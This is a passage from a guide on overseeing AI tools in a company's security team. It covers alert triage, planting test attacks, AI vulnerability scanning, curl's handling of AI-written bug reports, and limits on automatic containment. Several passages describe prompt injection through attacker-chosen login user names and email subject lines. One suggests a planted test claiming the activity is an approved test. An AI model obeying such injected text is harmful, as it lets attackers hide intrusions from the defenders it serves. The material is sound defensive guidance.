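- the access system refuses all the old credentials, and the agent's new ones carry only the permissions it needs;
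- a new test or alarm would have caught the fault sooner, and the team has tried it;
- it has made any notifications the law requires.

Replaying old failures is a good way to test a repair. The company could rerun the 90 requests in a test copy of the access system. Because those requests share one cause, 90 correct results would show that the team had fixed this fault but would be weak evidence about other requests, so the company should also rerun its 400 labelled requests. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its model had previously misbehaved, and reported that its new controls caught far more of the bad actions, according to IT Brief UK.

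If the update clearly caused the fault, the company can return to the previous version within a day or so, because the earlier tests and audits still apply to that version. The repaired update should start with a small share of requests, like any other new version. If the team cannot find the cause, it should let the agent only propose decisions and keep the agent's power to grant roles revoked.

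## AI tools inside the security team

The company's security team may also use AI tools to sort alerts, look for flaws in software or cut an infected machine off the network. The same controls apply, but mistakes are harder to find. An employee complains if the access agent wrongly refuses a request, but when a security tool dismisses a real attack, nobody notices until the attacker does visible damage, which may take months. Real attacks are also rare, so a tool can miss many of them and still be right about nearly every alert.

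Attackers also write some of the text these tools read. The log entry for a failed login includes whatever user name the attacker typed, and a malicious email has a subject line the attacker chose. Either could contain a prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a 2026 guide for security managers, therefore recommends safeguards wherever AI systems take in logs.

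### Sorting alerts

Security software raises an alert when it detects suspicious activity, and someone has to close the alert or pass it on for investigation. Many alerts are false alarms, although estimates of the share vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025), which promotes its authors' own system for sorting alerts, cites research that found nearly 99% were false alarms and industry reports that put the share at 40–45%.

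In a second invented example, the company's security team receives 5,000 alerts a week, of which 10 are real attacks. An AI tool closes 4,000 of them on its own and passes the rest to analysts. It wrongly closes 5% of the real attacks, or one every two weeks on average.

The team should judge this tool by its miss rate, the share of real attacks that it closes, rather than by the share of its closures that are correct. The tool is correct on 99.99% of the alerts it closes, but a tool that closed 4,000 alerts a week at random would still be correct on 99.8% of them while closing 8 real attacks.

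A random audit is a poor way to measure how often the tool closes real attacks. If the tool closes one real attack a fortnight and staff check 200 of the 4,000 alerts it closes each week, they have about a 2.5% chance each week of finding a missed attack. Over a year, they would find one or two of about 26. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an organisation gradually gains confidence in a platform's ability to suppress false alarms. The team in this example could gain the same confidence from months of clean audits while the tool continued to close real attacks.

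The most detailed evidence on missed attacks comes from Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack in several stages. The replay produced 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. For each alert, an agent had to search the logs and decide whether to close it. Five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made at most three searches before deciding, missed the fewest. At its miss rate, the invented team would miss four real attacks a week.

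Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Four of the five designs also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before passing it on, although a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

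Telling an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Another corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

Closing an alert is therefore the step that most needs a review point. For example, if the tool's searches returned nothing, the alert system could block the tool from closing the alert and send the alert to an analyst. Across the five designs, this rule would have caught 211 of the 602 misses, but it would also have sent analysts 937 harmless alerts. Where real attacks are as rare as in the invented example, analysts would have to review far more alerts for each miss caught, so the team might apply the rule only to alerts about administrator accounts and important servers.

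Tsegai and colleagues then designed their own system, in which one agent investigates an alert, a second challenges its conclusion and a third decides. The system may close an alert only if it finds evidence of a harmless explanation or has searched thoroughly. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts and cost about $0.11 an alert. The second and third agents mainly reduced false alarms. They don't seem to explain the better catch rate, because on a subset with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent caught 50 by itself, as many as the full system.

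These researchers were testing their own design, which they had adjusted on other alerts from the same recording. They ran each design once per alert, with a model that is now well out of date, so a newer model might miss less. In a second recording, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

Other tests contain very few real attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98% of 100 alerts correctly, but half of the alerts were real attacks. In a set of 35 alerts with only five real attacks, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each caught four. That result is compatible with a true catch rate from about 38% to 96%.

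### Planting test attacks

The team can measure the miss rate better by planting attacks, much as it plants errors to test human reviewers. It might replay the logs of an old attack with new dates and machine names, or have colleagues carry out a harmless version of an attack on a real machine. The team knows which alerts it planted, so it can count the misses among them without searching through thousands of closed alerts.

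If the team plants 60 attacks and the tool misses none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the miss rate. Equally strong evidence from random audits would require staff to check about 24,000 closed alerts without finding an attack, which would take 120 weeks at 200 a week. Lowering the limit to 1% would require about 300 planted attacks with no misses.

The result also applies only to attacks like the planted ones. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. Their system caught 217 of these but only one of the other five, missing all three alerts about another kind of scanning and one of the two about an attacker gaining wider permissions. A team that planted only those two kinds of scan would have concluded that the system missed almost nothing.

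The company should plant several kinds of attack and report the results for each kind separately. If it planted ten attacks of each of six kinds, the true miss rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 26% even if all ten were detected.

Some planted attacks should aim at the tool's known weaknesses. The team could delay the related logs so that the tool's searches come back empty, or write in the user name of a login attempt that the activity is an approved test. The team should keep the list of planted attacks where the tool cannot read it, but someone on duty should be able to check it before anyone shuts down a real machine because of a test.

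Planted test alerts won't include attack methods the team has never heard of, so after every real incident the team should also check whether the tool had closed an earlier alert about it.

### Finding flaws in software

An AI tool that looks for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) may report flaws that do not exist, which wastes the time of whoever checks them. It may also miss real ones without anyone noticing.

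In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues at two Berlin universities tested six models on the code of four add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites. Each add-on had one publicly known flaw. The researchers wrote five prompts and ran every combination of model, add-on and prompt three times. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding the known flaw in 63% of attempts, while the others found it in 35% to 48%. One of the four flaws was never found, in 90 attempts across all six models. Prompts that named the kind of flaw to look for worked better than open-ended ones, so a team could run a separate search for each common kind.

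The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All three runs agreed in 50% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, partly because it kept missing the same flaws.

Other studies of repeated runs found similar variation. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, reports in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* that three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and then 11 findings. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a single run found on average about 68–91% of the confirmed flaws that the same model found in two runs. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe. Repeating the scan and combining the results will find more flaws, but it also gives people more reports to check.

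A flaw that an AI tool reports in every run can still be a false alarm. Snyk (2026), a vendor that sells a competing kind of scanner, ran five set-ups of Anthropic's Claude five times each on ten small projects, for 250 runs in total. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that only Claude reported, 80 appeared in a single run. In one project, all 25 runs reported a database flaw that could not exist, because the function only printed the query. In another, all 25 reported a database flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed and that Snyk thinks is probably real.

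Before anyone files a report or changes the code, someone should review the suspected flaw by reproducing it in a test copy. Software can do some of this work. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from IBM Research that tries to trigger each suspected flaw and looks for a crash or similar sign. The tool reported 2,933 findings in 14 programs and obtained such evidence for 644. The others were not necessarily false, because the tool could not always set up a program for testing.

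The same tool also tests its repairs. The attack must fail on the repaired program, then succeed again when the tool removes the repair, which shows that the program had not simply stopped working. A person still has to judge how serious the flaw is and whether the repair is acceptable.

### How curl handled AI-written reports

Outsiders also use these tools and send in what they find. The best-documented case is curl, an open-source program for transferring data that has more than 20 billion installations. From 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the share of reports that were valid fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. In mid-2025 he estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning plausible but worthless text.

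Each report took three or four people at least 30 minutes, and sometimes up to three hours. Even at the low end, that is about 30 person-hours per real vulnerability when 5% of reports are valid, compared with 10 when 15% are. Stenberg notes that obvious rubbish takes only minutes to dismiss, but a long, well-written false report can take far longer.

The curl project first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it, according to the Linux news site LWN. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming was not enough. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

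Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the valid share had recovered to 15–16%, although almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the rewards may have driven off careless reporters, but AI models also improved during these months, so one cannot tell from curl's experience which mattered more. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, most of them detailed and credible. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that the team had never experienced this level of pressure.

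The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg writes that the maintainers rested and returned to neglected work, and that no emergency arose, though he could not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the break. The backlog he feared did not appear. In his weekly email of 8 August 2026, he counted seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them valid. But the relief was only partial, because the team paused its assessment of reports again shortly before a release in early September (email of 5 September 2026).

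Stenberg still recommends AI scanners, which he considers much better than older code analysers. They had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he writes that someone scanned the code with Anthropic's Mythos model and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

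The limit is therefore how many reports people can check, whether the reports are good or bad. A company could reduce this work by requiring each report to include a demonstration of the flaw that the company can run automatically in an isolated environment. The curl project already does something similar for proposed code changes, which have to pass about 200 automatic checks before people spend time on them.

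### Automatic containment

Containment means limiting an ongoing attack, for example by cutting a machine off the network or suspending an account. The likely failure is isolating a healthy machine. An attacker could also cause this by making an important server look infected so that the company's tool takes it offline.

The Australian Signals Directorate accepts some automatic containment. It recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and says autonomous actions should be narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible. An AI tool may carry out several prepared response plans at machine speed, as long as people oversee high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the tool should propose an action for a person to review. The agency also warns against poorly governed connections that let AI tools act directly in operational systems or in systems that must stay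 available.

Isolating a machine changes its state, so on a strict reading of the advice, every isolation needs approval. It makes more sense if people can give that approval beforehand. For example, the head of security could decide once that the tool may isolate any office laptop that shows certain signs of infection.

The agency advises testing such tools in the organisation's own environment, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, because a vendor's demonstration is not enough. It also recommends practising how to carry on when the tool fails. In its July 2026 notice on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate still expected agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. Neither document gives error rates for containment, so an organisation has to measure its own. It could start by limiting the tool to proposing isolations,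 as with the access agent, and having analysts judge the proposals.

### Speed or approval

An attacker who controls one machine can use it to reach others, so a delay in approval may let the attack spread. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that attackers now use AI to work faster, which leaves defenders less time to respond. At night, approval may have to wait until someone wakes up.

When an AI tool isolates a machine from the network, a hospital may be unable to look up patients' medicines, or a factory may be unable to run a production line. Reconnecting the machine does not give a patient the treatment they missed. Because real attacks are rare, even an accurate tool will isolate healthy machines fairly often.

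Suppose the invented team's tool isolates a machine in 8 of the 10 real attacks each week, and wrongly does so for 0.1% of the 4,990 harmless alerts. That makes about 5 wrong isolations, so 8 out of 13 are right. Acting immediately is better on average if:

8 × harm from waiting for approval > 5 × harm from a wrong isolation

The tool should therefore act alone only where a wrong isolation does less than 1.6 times as much harm as waiting would. The harm from waiting includes only what happens during the wait, because a person would probably approve the isolation eventually. Automatic action therefore gains little if an analyst answers within five minutes, but it may gain a lot if approval takes two hours at night.

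For an office laptop, a wrong isolation might cost someone an hour's work, while an attacker with two free hours could reach the company's file servers. For a server that holds patients' medicine records, a single wrong isolation could be worse than a short delay. The rules should therefore depend on the machine, as in these invented examples:

| System | What the tool may do alone | What needs a person |
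|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | Isolate it, up to five an hour | Any more than five an hour |
| Ordinary staff account | Suspend it and alert the analyst on call | Restoring it |
| Shared server | Block connections to unfamiliar addresses | Full isolation |
| Hospital or factory equipment | Raise an alarm | Any change, under a plan agreed with the people who run the equipment |

These should be hard limits. The tool's credential should not work on protected equipment. The network software should enforce the cap so that a faulty update cannot disconnect the whole office. The company could also make each isolation expire unless a person confirms it. Expiry limits the harm from a mistaken isolation, but a real attacker regains the machine if nobody responds in time.

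Letting the tool act without waiting for approval is easiest to justify for laptops and ordinary accounts, which are numerous and easy to restore. For equipment that people's safety depends on, a person should approve the action first, even though some attacks will spread further as a result. If approval is too slow, the organisation should first put someone on call who can answer within minutes, and only then consider giving the tool more power.
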